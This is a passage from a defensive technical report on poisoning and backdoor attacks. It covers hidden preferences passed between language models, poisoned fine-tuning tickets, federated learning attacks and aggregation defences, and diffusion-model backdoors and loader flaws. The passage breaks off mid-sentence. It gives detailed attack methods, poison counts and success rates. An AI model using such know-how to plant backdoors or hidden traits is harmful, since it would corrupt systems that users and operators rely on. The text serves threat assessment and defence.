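The effect is fragile even with a shared base. Nief and colleagues found that it usually faded if the student's standing instructions changed after training, and that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. But Tang and colleagues saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so avoiding adapters is not a dependable defence.

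Choosing a teacher from a different model family is not enough to stop a hidden preference from passing to the student if the teacher writes ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, a Gemma-3 model gave brief answers to everyday questions under a hidden instruction to favour a subject such as Ronald Reagan. Filters removed every answer that referred to the favoured subject. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the remaining answers, named Reagan as a favourite in 74% of tests, and Qwen3-14B did so in 96%. Neither did so when trained on clean data.

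Reading such a dataset may not help. A model that knew the method and the target flagged at most 6% of the poisoned answers. The researchers did not formally test human reviewers. Having another model rewrite every answer worked unevenly. In GPT-4.1 mini, it cut mentions of Reagan to 24%, compared with 78% after removing a random tenth of the data, but it did not reduce mentions of the United Kingdom. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies hidden traits from the student's adapter instead, which is another reason to keep adapters as separate files.

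*Phantom Transfer* normally used datasets that were 100% poisoned, and the effect weakened as the poisoned share fell. The risk is therefore greatest when one supplier, such as a contractor, generates the whole training set. The insurer should ask which model wrote the examples and what instructions it had, and should treat that model's operator as someone with write access to the training data.

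### An invented example: 200 hostile tickets

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on 50,000 customer tickets and the replies to them. One hostile party wrote 200 of the tickets.

Share: 200 ÷ 50,000 = 0.4%

Count: 200

The share is below the lowest that Bowen and colleagues tested, but the count is twice their highest. The count is also well above the 50 to 90 examples that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo even when the dataset held 100,000. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 examples were enough to make a model misjudge up to 55.6% of test passages that contained a trigger. The insurer should assume that 200 examples could plant a simple backdoor. They would probably do less to shift the model's general preferences, where the share seems to matter more.

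The attacker in these experiments had more control over the training data than a customer does. A customer writes the ticket, but a clerk writes the reply that the model learns to imitate, so a malicious customer would have to get clerks to write the wrong reply 200 times. An employee of an outsourced call centre who both logs and answers tickets could write all 200 examples directly. The insurer should therefore count the training examples from each reply author as well as from each customer.

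Suppose it allows at most 10 tickets per account and has staff read 1,000 tickets chosen at random. If every hostile ticket looks suspicious, the chance that the reviewers miss them all is

(1 − 1,000 ÷ 50,000)²⁰⁰ = 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

If only one in ten looks suspicious, there are 20 to find, and the chance of missing them all rises to 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%. The checks compare as follows:

| Check, used alone | One account sent all 200 | 20 accounts sent 10 each |
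|---|---|---|
| Limit of 10 tickets per account | Removes 190 | Removes none |
| Reading everything from the 50 busiest accounts | Finds the account | Probably misses all 20 |
| Random review, every hostile ticket suspicious | 98% chance of finding one | 98% |
| Random review, one in ten suspicious | 33% chance of finding one | 33% |
| Linking accounts with the same payment or contact details | Adds nothing | May expose the group |

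The per-account limit is the check that takes the least work, and it keeps an attacker with a single account from adding as many poisoned examples as any of these experiments needed. It fails if an attacker can freely create accounts, so the insurer should accept tickets only from customers with a policy number, or link related accounts before it applies the limit. When a reviewer finds one hostile ticket, staff should pull all other tickets by the same author, because the reviewed sample will have contained only about four of the 200 hostile tickets.

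Someone with access to the training set could still add examples after the review. To guard against this, the insurer can record a hash of the approved dataset and require a second person to confirm that the training set still matches the hash before training starts.

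## Federated training: attacks under realistic conditions

The insurer can review its 50,000 tickets and record their hash because it holds all of them. In federated learning, nobody holds the whole training set. Five hospitals might use federated learning to build a shared model that spots disease in scans if privacy law stops them from pooling their patients' records.

### One training round

Most systems use federated averaging (FedAvg), a method from researchers at Google. Training repeats four steps, often for hundreds of rounds:

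1. The server sends the current model to the clients taking part in the round.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a short time.
3. Each client subtracts the weights it received from the weights it ended with, and sends the server this difference, called an update.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the model.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, write the last step as

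Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ + Σ wᵢ × Δᵢ, where wᵢ = nᵢ ÷ Σ nⱼ

Gₜ is the model after round t, Δᵢ is the update from client i, and nᵢ is the number of examples that client trained on. Both sums cover the clients in that round.

Suppose the five hospitals hold 40,000, 30,000, 15,000, 10,000 and 5,000 records. The smallest has a weight of 5%. But if the server simply accepts the number each hospital reports, the smallest could claim 50,000 records:

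50,000 ÷ 145,000 ≈ 34%

To prevent this, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for federated attacks and defences, gives every client the same weight. A client then gains nothing by lying about how many records it holds, but the smallest hospital has a weight of 20%, four times its share of the records.

Federated training is used to keep records at the hospitals, so the server cannot inspect them. It receives only a long list of numbers from each hospital. An odd list might come from poisoned records, or from a hospital that treats unusual patients. This is true whether the model classifies scans, predicts text or generates images by diffusion.

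### Phones and hospitals

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) distinguishes two forms of federated learning. Many-device training (researchers call it cross-device) involves a huge number of clients, often millions of phones, and only a small subset takes part in each round. One example is training a phone keyboard to predict the next word. Consortium training (cross-silo) typically involves tens to hundreds of organisations, sometimes only a handful, and all of them take part in every round.

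An organisation's position also determines what it can see and do:

| Role | What it can see | What it can do about poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, which runs the server | The combined model, and each client's update unless encryption hides it | Vet clients, limit or compare updates, test the model between rounds |
| Participant | Its own data and the combined model | Check its own data, test the model on its own cases |
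| Buyer of the finished model | The finished model, or only its outputs | Ask how the training worked, test the model before use |

A hospital in a consortium usually both helps train the model and uses it, so it can run tests that an outside buyer cannot. But it knows no more than the buyer about the other hospitals' records.

### Published attacks under harder conditions

Chen and colleagues argue that much of the research gives attackers advantages they would lack in a real system. Some papers assume that hostile clients take part in every round, that 20% to 50% of clients are hostile, or that the attacker sees honest clients' updates before preparing its own. Others have the attacker enlarge its update until it dominates the average, which can visibly damage the model.

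To test how well the attacks work without these advantages, the researchers built a system with 100 clients, from which the server randomly picked 10 for each round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were hostile, and the server used FedAvg without any defence. The researchers re-ran six published backdoor attacks, only four of which worked with text and tables.

The team ran each attack under two conditions. In the ideal condition, clients had similar data, equally capable devices and reliable connections. In the practical condition, data differed between clients, some devices did less training and some updates never arrived. The team averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds, because the final round alone might reflect a brief peak.

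| Data | Model and number of rounds | Result under practical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10: 60,000 small photographs | ResNet18, 2,000 | Several attacks still had high success rates, some with large swings between rounds |
| FEMNIST: handwritten characters | ResNet18, 2,000 | Large swings between rounds |
| IMDB and AGNews: film reviews and news articles | TinyBERT, 500 | Several attacks still had high success rates, and the stronger ones cost little accuracy |
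| Texas100: 67,330 hospital discharge records | Simple neural network, 500 | One attack stayed effective; three did much worse |
| Purchase100: 197,324 shopping histories | Simple neural network, 500 | One attack peaked at a single share of hostile clients, where the model's accuracy collapsed |

Several of the attacks looked almost uniformly strong under ideal conditions, but in the practical runs, adding hostile clients did not always help the attacker. The result on hospital records is the most relevant to a medical consortium, and it is only partly reassuring because one attack, EdgeCase, stayed effective. EdgeCase uses rare inputs that seldom appear in honest clients' data, so training on that data does little to undo the attack's effect.

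The paper supports the claim that published success rates are a poor guide to real systems, but it does not supply better rates. It gives its results as charts without exact figures, omits the results for attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy, and does not state how much of each hostile client's data was poisoned. The listed settings for the two conditions differ only in how uneven the clients were, so the experiment does not show how much protection came from choosing clients at random.

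The same paper compares 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities, and 11 of them list no defence against poisoning:

| Poisoning defence listed | Platforms |
|---|---|
| None | TensorFlow Federated (Google), FLUTE (Microsoft), FATE (WeBank), MindSpore Federated (Huawei), PySyft (OpenMined), FedLearner (ByteDance), PaddleFL (Baidu), FedScale, FedML, FedLab, PFLlib |
| Krum, in two cases with other methods | IBM Federated Learning, FederatedScope (Alibaba), Flower |

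All 14 platforms list at least one technique for protecting privacy, so their developers have put more work into keeping data secret than into checking what clients send. Six of the 14 are research simulators. Of the eight that the paper classes as suitable for real deployments, six list no defence. Many of the entries rest on papers and code from 2020 to 2022, so a coordinator should check the current version of its platform and whether any defence it offers is switched on.

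### What random selection prevents

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of random selection with 100 clients, 10 of them chosen per round. An attacker who wants at least four hostile clients in a round, with 99% probability, would need to control at least 71 of the 100. That figure is correct if the server makes ten independent draws and might pick the same client twice. A server normally picks ten different clients, which lowers the number slightly:

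| Method of choosing | Hostile clients | Chance of at least four in a round |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 70 | 98.9% |
| Independent draws | 71 | 99.1% |
| Ten different clients | 68 | 98.9% |
| Ten different clients | 69 | 99.1% |

The correction from 71 to 69 hardly matters. The assumption that an attacker needs four hostile clients, almost every time, matters much more. If the attacker needs only one, the chance of having it in a given round is:

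- 1 hostile client in 100: 10%
- 5 hostile clients in 100: 42%
- 10 hostile clients in 100: 67%

A single hostile phone would still take part in about 50 of 500 rounds. The paper also calls an attack lasting five rounds in a row almost impossible, with a 0.001% chance (0.1⁵), but that is the chance that one particular client takes part in five particular rounds. With 10 hostile clients, the chance that at least one takes part in each of those rounds is about 0.67⁵, or 13%.

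The number of devices is the stronger protection in many-device training. According to Mouri and colleagues, earlier research suggests that an attacker typically has to control about 20% of the clients, which would be 200,000 phones in a system with a million. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues made a similar case in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), which evaluates attacks on systems in commercial use. As Mouri and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that attacks requiring many hostile clients to cooperate are impractical because coordination is expensive and risks detection.

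*XFED* describes an attack meant to work without coordination between infected phones. Malware on each phone prepares its own harmful update, using only what is on that phone and the models the server has sent. Mouri and colleagues report that the attack got past eight defences on six datasets. But the attacker still has to infect a large share of the phones, and a coordinator who measures accuracy would probably notice the attack, because it is designed to make the model worse at everything.

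Backdoors seem to need fewer hostile clients. Dao and colleagues tested them with random selection and 10% of clients hostile, so on CIFAR-10 an average of one hostile client took part in each round. The attacks began after the model had finished its main training and lasted 300 rounds. Against plain FedAvg, these were the average success rates over the last 30 rounds:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 photographs | FEMNIST handwriting |
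|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58% | 65% |
| Pattern split among hostile clients | 38% | 0.2% |
| Rare natural inputs | 47% | 92% |
| Pattern optimised against the current model (A3FL) | 97% | 60% |
| Pattern from a trained generator (IBA) | 100% | 98% |

The split-pattern attack is the clearest evidence that selecting clients at random protects a model. Each hostile client trains the model on one piece of the trigger, so the attack works best when all of them take part together. Random selection seldom picks them all at once, and the attack did worse under it than a plain fixed pattern did. The attack succeeded more often when the team restored the original paper's assumption that hostile clients take part together.

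The other rows show that random selection does not protect against every attack. Some of the backdoors also lasted after the attack stopped. On CIFAR-10, the fixed pattern still worked more than half the time 263 rounds later. The figures for optimised triggers need some caution, because part of their success comes from ordinary weaknesses in image models. On the same photographs, such a trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything.

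Controlling 10% of clients also means compromising 10 devices in a system of 100, but 100,000 in a system of a million phones. Dao and colleagues' results are a reason for concern in a small system, such as a few thousand sensors from one manufacturer that share a software flaw. They do not show that a few hostile phones could control a national keyboard model.

### Five hospitals present in every round

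In a consortium of five, there is no selection. A hostile hospital takes part in every round, and there are few honest participants to dilute its updates. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, the two situations compare as follows:

| | One hostile phone among 100, with 10 chosen per round | One hostile hospital among 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds it joins | 10% | 100% |
| Its weight when present | 10% | 20% |
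| Its average weight over all rounds | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of joining five given rounds in a row | 0.001% | 100% |

The phone misses nine rounds on average between those it joins, and honest updates in those rounds can weaken its effect on the model. The hospital joins every round, so it can reinforce its backdoor each time.

Mouri and colleagues consider cooperating attackers unrealistic in consortium training, because each client is a trusted organisation with its own security staff and regular monitoring. It would indeed be hard to break into several hospitals and coordinate the attack unnoticed. But an attacker who controls one hospital's training server, or a dishonest employee with access to it, already holds a fifth of the model's weight and needs no accomplices.

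Constant presence does not guarantee success, though. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained a classifier of simple drawings with ten clients, all present in each of 50 rounds. Hostile clients added a small white pattern to 20% of their training drawings and labelled them as doughnuts. The success rates under FedAvg were:

| Hostile clients out of 10 | Triggered drawings classified as doughnuts |
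|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 21.9% |
| 5 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 54.7% |

One hostile client among ten achieved almost nothing. With three or more hostile clients, the attack's success rate was still rising when training ended, and final accuracy on clean drawings was at most 0.8 percentage points below the run without an attack. The clients could change only the model's last layer, about 1% of its weights, which made the attacker's task harder. One hostile hospital among five counts for twice as much as one client among ten, but these studies didn't test that case.

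The same experiment shows that the number of hostile clients can be a poor guide to the damage they can do. In another attack, the hostile clients relabelled circles as doughnuts without using a trigger. Three clients who held 64% of all the circles made the model misclassify 12.6% of circles, while five who held 21% had no effect. In a hospital consortium, one specialist centre may hold most of the scans of a rare disease and could then control how the model classifies that disease, even if the centre's weight in the overall average is small. The coordinator should therefore ask each hospital how many examples of each diagnosis it contributes, as well as how many records.

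### Why two language-model studies seem to disagree

Two papers report very different attack success rates for federated training of language models. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) reports a rate above 70% when 2% of each client's data was poisoned. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 10% with one compromised client. In both papers, ten clients trained adapters for models with about 7 billion parameters.

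| Setting | Zhao and colleagues | *FedGraph*, one compromised client |
|---|---|---|
| Clients with poisoned data | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Poisoned share of those clients' data | 2% | 50% |
| Poisoned share of all data, if clients hold equal amounts | 2% | 5% |
| Training rounds | 100 | 10 or 20 (the paper gives both) |
| Attack success | Over 70% | About 10% on average |

The *FedGraph* attacker probably used more poison in total, but the poison affected only one update in ten, and averaging diluted it. In the other experiment, all ten updates pushed the weights slightly in the same direction, so averaging preserved the backdoor.

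Zhao and colleagues' own tests support this explanation. When they poisoned 10% of the data at one client and none elsewhere, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. With four such clients, it succeeded more than 60% of the time. If the clients held equal amounts of data, the four-client attack poisoned 4% of the total, yet it succeeded no more often than an attack with 2% spread across all ten clients. The number of clients with poisoned data therefore explains most of the apparent disagreement, although the longer training may also have helped the attack.

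*FedGraph* tested five kinds of trigger, and the 10% success rate for one compromised client is the average across them. Three never worked, one worked 13% of the time and one 37%. The average rose to 16% with two compromised clients and 38% with three. These rates may not carry over to a well-trained system. The model trained with FedAvg had a perplexity above 250,000 in the paper's test of general writing quality, which suggests that it wrote very poor text.

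In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, every client is honest, and the attacker publishes poisoned examples where all the clients get training data. One of the triggers was the ordinary word "Firstly". Five hospitals could easily end up in this position if they all added the same public set of medical questions to their records, or hired the same contractor to write examples. Because vetting the hospitals would not help, a consortium should list every outside source that more than one member uses and inspect those sources before training. It can do this without seeing any patient's records.

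### Clipping, medians and trusted reference data

A coordinator that can see individual updates can limit a hostile one in several ways. Each relies on an assumption about how hostile updates differ from honest ones.

Clipping shrinks any update that exceeds a set maximum size. It works if the attacker has to send large updates to have an effect.

For each weight, median aggregation takes the middle value of the clients' proposed changes instead of the average. If five hospitals propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.0 to the same weight, the average is 1.96 but the median is 0.2, so the extreme value has no influence. A related method, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Both methods assume that most clients are honest and that a hostile value will stand out from the honest clients' values.

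Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. It assumes that honest updates resemble one another more than hostile ones do. In its basic form, it discards the other clients' updates from that round, which is a serious drawback for hospitals that joined the consortium to share their experience.

Dao and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10. In the first two columns below, hostile clients sent subtle updates whenever the server picked them. In the last column, all the hostile clients sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round.

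| Method | Fixed pattern, repeated | Optimised pattern (A3FL), repeated | Fixed pattern, one enlarged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 58% | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping | 49% | 90% | 0% |
| Median | 60% | 99% | 50% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 100% | 1% |
| Krum | 5% | 32% | 76% |

Clipping and the trimmed mean stopped the attack that used enlarged updates but did little against the repeated attack. Krum stopped the repeated attack but did little against the enlarged updates, because they were similar enough to count as close neighbours. On the handwriting data, Krum also failed against triggers made from rare natural inputs, which succeeded 97% of the time. A coordinator using only one of these methods should first decide which attack it expects. A hospital that takes part in every round is more likely to use the repeated attack, since it has no reason to rush.

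FLTrust gives the server a reference point of its own. The server keeps a small set of clean examples, called the root set, and in each round trains a copy of the model on it. This produces a trusted update, Δ₀. In Perifanis and Pavlidis' description, the server then scores each client's update by whether it points in a similar direction:

sₖ = max(0, cos(Δₖ, Δ₀))

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they are opposed, and an opposed update has no influence. The server rescales every update to the length of Δ₀ and averages them, weighted by their scores, so a client can no longer gain influence by sending a larger update or by claiming to have more data.

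With a root set of 1,000 drawings, FLTrust reduced the success of the doughnut backdoor from 21.9% to 1.8% with three hostile clients, and from 31.3% to 4.0% with five. Accuracy on clean drawings did not fall. FLTrust never excluded a hostile client, because most of each hostile client's data was clean and its updates mostly pointed in the right direction. When all ten clients were hostile, the backdoor still succeeded 50.2% of the time. The hostile clients in this test followed the normal training procedure and did not try to imitate the trusted update, so a more careful attacker might do better.

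FLTrust also depends on the root set being clean and similar to the clients' data. Mouri and colleagues object that a server which stores clients' data breaks a basic principle of federated learning. The objection is weaker if the root set doesn't come from the clients. Perifanis and Pavlidis took theirs from the data used to train the model before the federated stage. A medical consortium could use scans from patients who had consented, but it would also need examples of rare diagnoses, because a single hospital may hold most of those cases.

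All these methods struggle when poisoned data is widespread among clients. Zhao and colleagues found that Krum and another filter, FreqFed, kept attack success near zero while fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, but failed once most of them did. *FedGraph*'s own defence looks for groups of clients whose updates are unusually similar. It detected 95.5% of hostile clients in its main test, with up to four of the ten hostile. With only one hostile client, the case a small consortium has most reason to fear, it detected just 30% to 40%, because no other client was sending similar malicious updates.

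### Secure aggregation hides what the defences need

Everything in the previous part requires the server to see each client's update. Many systems prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. In one common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret list of random numbers. One client adds the numbers to its update and the other subtracts them, so each update looks random to the server, but the numbers cancel out in the sum.

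The privacy concern is real because an update can reveal something about the data that produced it. In one test by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the server used a single update to identify every category in a client's five private drawings, though its attempts to reconstruct the drawings produced only generic shapes. For a hospital, even a list of the diagnoses in a small batch of records could be sensitive. When the server saw only the average of the updates from five or ten clients, its estimates of how many drawings belonged to each category were less accurate than a uniform guess.

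Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, so it cannot take a median, run Krum, compute an FLTrust score or clip individual updates. It could ask clients to clip their own updates, but a hostile client would ignore the request. In the platform comparison by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 7 of the 14 platforms list secure aggregation. IBM Federated Learning and Flower list both secure aggregation and Krum, but this does not show that a coordinator can use the two together.

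*FedGraph* tested adding random noise to updates, a form of differential privacy. Noise strong enough to block all five backdoors also reduced the model's answers to nonsense. Weaker noise, adjusted to the size of the updates, left attack success between 47% and 87%.

A consortium therefore has to decide which risk worries it more. If its members trust the coordinator, they can let it see individual updates under a contract that forbids reconstructing data, and use FLTrust or a similar defence. Such a contract is realistic for five hospitals that know each other, but not for a million phone owners. If the law or the members rule out sharing individual updates, the hospitals have to do the checks themselves. Each one can control who has access to its training server, inspect its own data and any shared sources, and test every new version of the model on patient records it kept out of training.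 Those tests would reveal a loss of accuracy on a particular disease, but probably not a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

A company that buys the finished model can do none of this, but it can ask the coordinator how many clients took part in each round, how much weight the largest had, whether the clients shared a data source, and whether the server could see individual updates. If the same five hospitals took part in every round and used secure aggregation, the coordinator could not have singled out a poisoned update during training.

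## Diffusion models: an image generator built from outside parts

An organisation can depend on many outside parties without joining a federated project. An image generator, for example, often combines files from several publishers. Suppose the insurer's marketing team makes pictures for its website with Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators. The team adds an adapter that gives the pictures a watercolour style, and a ControlNet, a module that makes a picture follow a sketch or a pose. The publisher of each file has write access to part of the finished system.

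### From random noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged images. The training software mixes each image with random noise, and the model tries to work out which part is noise. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, write the mixture at step t as

xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. When ᾱₜ is 0.81, the software adds 0.9 times the image to about 0.44 times the noise, and the picture is still recognisable. When ᾱₜ is 0.01, it adds 0.1 times the image to 0.995 times the noise, and almost nothing of the picture is left.

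To make a new picture, the software works in the opposite direction:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers.
2. The random-number source supplies a block of pure noise.
3. The denoiser, the main neural network, predicts the noise in the block. The encoded prompt, the adapter and the ControlNet all influence this prediction.
4. The scheduler uses the prediction to remove some of the noise. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat, for example 50 times.
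5. A decoder expands the result into a full-size picture.

Someone could replace any of these parts without touching the others:

| Part | What it does | Who supplies it to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Turns the prompt into numbers | Publisher of the base model |
| Denoiser | Predicts the noise at each step | Publisher of the base model |
| Scheduler | Sets how much noise to remove at each step | Authors of the software library |
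| Random-number source | Supplies the starting noise | Authors of the software library |
| Adapter | Adds a style or subject | An account on a model hub |
| ControlNet | Makes the picture follow a sketch or pose | Another account on a model hub |

A matching hash for the denoiser would leave the other five unchecked.

### Triggers in the prompt and in the noise

An attack on the text encoder can leave the denoiser's file unchanged. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe one such attack, Rickrolling, from 2023, in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*. The attacker retrains the encoder so that a prompt containing the trigger produces the same numbers as a different prompt the attacker chose. The denoiser then draws the attacker's prompt correctly. In their tests, the trigger was the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks like the Latin "o" on screen, so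 an employee who pasted a prompt from a website would probably not notice it.

BadT2I, another attack from 2023, uses poisoned pairs of images and captions, and one version responds to an invisible character. The insurer can block both character triggers by deleting anything outside its own alphabet before the encoder reads the prompt. This does not block triggers made of ordinary words, such as "beautiful cat", the test trigger for EvilEdit. That 2024 attack changes a few of the denoiser's weights directly, without any training data, and takes one second according to the paper's title.

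The earliest attacks put the trigger in the starting noise. According to Wang and colleagues, BadDiffusion (2023) was the first to backdoor a diffusion model that makes images without a prompt. During training, the attacker mixes a little of the trigger into the noise at each step and pairs it with a picture of their choice. The trained model generates that picture whenever the trigger appears in the starting noise.

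Early attacks of this kind typically needed to poison 10% of the training images. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, report a success rate above 85% with 0.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They first search for a trigger that already pushes the clean model towards the chosen picture, so the later training has less to change. With 5% poison, the attack needed three to five passes through the data to reach a success rate of nearly 100%, whereas earlier methods needed 30 to 50 passes and twice as much poison. The attacker in this scenario fine-tunes and publishes the model, so they can use as much poison as they like. Using less mainly saves time and leaves fewer traces.

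A trigger in the noise is also hard to use against the insurer, because software on the insurer's own server generates the noise. An attacker could not insert the trigger through a prompt and would have to compromise that software as well.

*Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) describes Nightshade, a 2024 method that makes invisible changes to correctly labelled images. A small number of these images can cause a model to produce a picture of one thing when asked for another. The attack needs no trigger and is targeted poisoning in NIST's terms.

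None of these attacks changes the scheduler. Switching it is no defence, because backdoors in the denoiser kept working with different schedulers in the research that Wang and colleagues summarise.

### A backdoor in the ControlNet

The watercolour adapter is a risk for the same reason as any language-model adapter. In MasqLoRA (2026), the attacker puts the whole backdoor in an adapter and leaves the base model unchanged. The test trigger was "cool car", a phrase someone might easily type by accident.

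A ControlNet also leaves the base model unchanged. It is a second network that reads the designer's sketch and corrects the denoiser's prediction at every step:

final prediction = denoiser's prediction + ControlNet's correction

Lapid and Dubin tested whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data can backdoor a ControlNet. They used 1,000 training images of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet and 1,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ. To make a poisoned example, they put a logo in the corner of an image, extracted the outlines as the software normally would, and paired the outlines with an explicit picture. They then trained ControlNets for two versions of Stable Diffusion and tested them on 100 other images from each dataset.

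An attack counted as a success only if a classifier rated the result as explicit and the result also resembled the attacker's picture. These were the success rates:

| Training images | Model | 1% poisoned (10 images) | 5% (50 images) | 10% (100 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
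| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

Ten images were therefore enough for a fairly reliable backdoor in three of the four cases. But on portraits, the backdoor's success rate with Stable Diffusion 2 fell from 98% to 74% when the researchers used five times as much poison. With 100 test images, chance could shift a result by several percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 24. Training runs may vary a great deal, and the table has only one figure for each combination, so none of these percentages is a dependable estimate.

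The experiment also cannot show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the dataset. In a dataset of 100,000 images, ten might still be enough if it depends on the number, but the attacker would need 1,000 if it depends on the share.

The trigger logo covered a tenth of the image, though Lapid and Dubin call it subtle. Anyone who looked through the training set would also see the explicit pictures, and a standard filter would probably remove them. The insurer cannot inspect or filter the training set, because it downloads the finished ControlNet without the data. A less conspicuous target, such as a rival's logo on an umbrella, might also get past a filter.

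The attack's success depended on how strongly the ControlNet influenced the picture, which the insurer can set on a scale where 1 is full strength. In the models with 5% poison, the backdoor almost never worked below 0.4, and in most cases it was fully active by 0.7. Lowering the setting is useful for testing a suspicious ControlNet, but it is a poor permanent defence because it also makes the picture follow the sketch less closely.

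The attacker must also get the logo into the sketch, which is difficult if only the insurer's designers draw the sketches, but easy if customers upload their own on a public website. Lapid and Dubin work for DeepKeep, an AI security company that stands to benefit from demand for such checks. Their point about supply is still fair, because Hugging Face hosted more than 1,100 ControlNets at the time, and almost anyone could add another.

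### The random-number source

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula. The same starting value, or seed, always gives the same sequence. If the scheduler adds no further noise, the starting noise and the prompt determine the picture.

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) exploits this by replacing the function that supplies the noise. The attacker first needs to run code in the victim's software environment, for instance through a malicious package, a tampered container image (a ready-made bundle of software) or a script in a model repository. The model's weights stay identical to the official release, so a hash check or weight scan does not detect the attack.

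When the attacker knew the prompt in advance, the attack reproduced a chosen picture exactly in 100 trials on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL. When the attacker did not know the prompt, the influence was much weaker. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, hijacked pictures scored 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for unrelated ones. Only this weaker version works independently of the prompt, although the researchers say in the paper's summary that the attack as a whole does.

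According to the same summary, the attack is inherently undetectable by existing checks on models and content. However, the insurer could catch the basic version by running one prompt several times without setting a seed. If the noise is fixed, the pictures would be identical instead of varying as they normally do. An attacker could avoid this test by replacing the noise only occasionally, so the insurer should also compare its installed packages with trusted copies.

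You et al. propose a hardware device that draws random numbers from quantum effects. It worked in their tests, reducing the similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 1.00 to 0.18. But the device also bypassed the compromised function by sending its output straight into the pipeline. An ordinary random-number generator that the attacker had not altered should have the same effect, so the experiment does not justify buying quantum hardware.

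The altered pictures would be a minor part of this incident for the insurer. An attacker who can replace a function on the server can probably also read passwords and customer data there, as the malicious files on Hugging Face did.

### The library that loads the parts

Many developers assemble these pipelines with diffusers, Hugging Face's library for diffusion models. Like the transformers library, it uses the trust_remote_code setting to stop a repository from running its own code without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) describes flaws that let a repository run code despite this safeguard. The security company Zafran found the flaws in diffusers, which is downloaded about seven million times a month.

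The flaws had a common cause. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker could exploit any difference between the two:

| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | How code got past the check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The loader accepted a file with a particular default name that the check ignored |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The publisher changed the repository between the check and the download, a gap of about 0.3 seconds |
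| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | Three further variants, one of which affected models loaded from a local copy |

The publisher of a popular repository could exploit even the 0.3-second gap by switching briefly to a malicious version and then switching back. Some of the many people downloading at that moment would get the malicious code, and anyone who inspected the repository a minute later would find it clean. The attack worked only on a first download, before the library had saved its own copy.

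Hugging Face released diffusers 0.38.0 on 1 May 2026, which fixed the flaws by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran published its research on 27 July and also reported a similar flaw in transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged. The insurer should therefore record the library version as well as the models. Old container images are a particular concern because they can keep a vulnerable version in use long after staff have updated their own computers.

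### When the trigger comes out in the pictures

Most of the attacks on the denoiser described so far alter the weights or the training process. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (NeurIPS 2024), Pan and colleagues asked what happens if the attacker changes only the training images. They used the method of the 2017 attack on image classifiers, adding a patch to some images and giving them the wrong label.

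The poisoned generators sometimes produced pictures that did not match the prompt. The patch also appeared in a larger share of the generated pictures than of the training images, which the researchers call trigger amplification. For instance, if 5% of the training images for a prompt had the patch, more than 5% of the pictures generated from that prompt might have it.

Amplification can help a defender who suspects a dataset has been poisoned. They can train a generator on it, produce a large batch of pictures and look for a recurring mark, which will be more common in those pictures than in the original data. But an organisation that trains another model on the generated pictures could pass the mark on in greater concentration.

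### What the detectors catch

Three detectors from 2026 look for signs that a prompt has activated a backdoor. They differ in how much access they need.

Li, Liu and colleagues' detector, NDDL, needs the model's weights. It learns from ordinary prompts alone how the denoiser's internal measurements change from one step to the next, and flags any prompt whose changes depart from that pattern. To find the trigger, it replaces each word in turn with a bland one and checks whether the anomaly shrinks.

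Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Sentinel*, use only a log of the denoiser's noise predictions. Their detector compares neighbouring steps:

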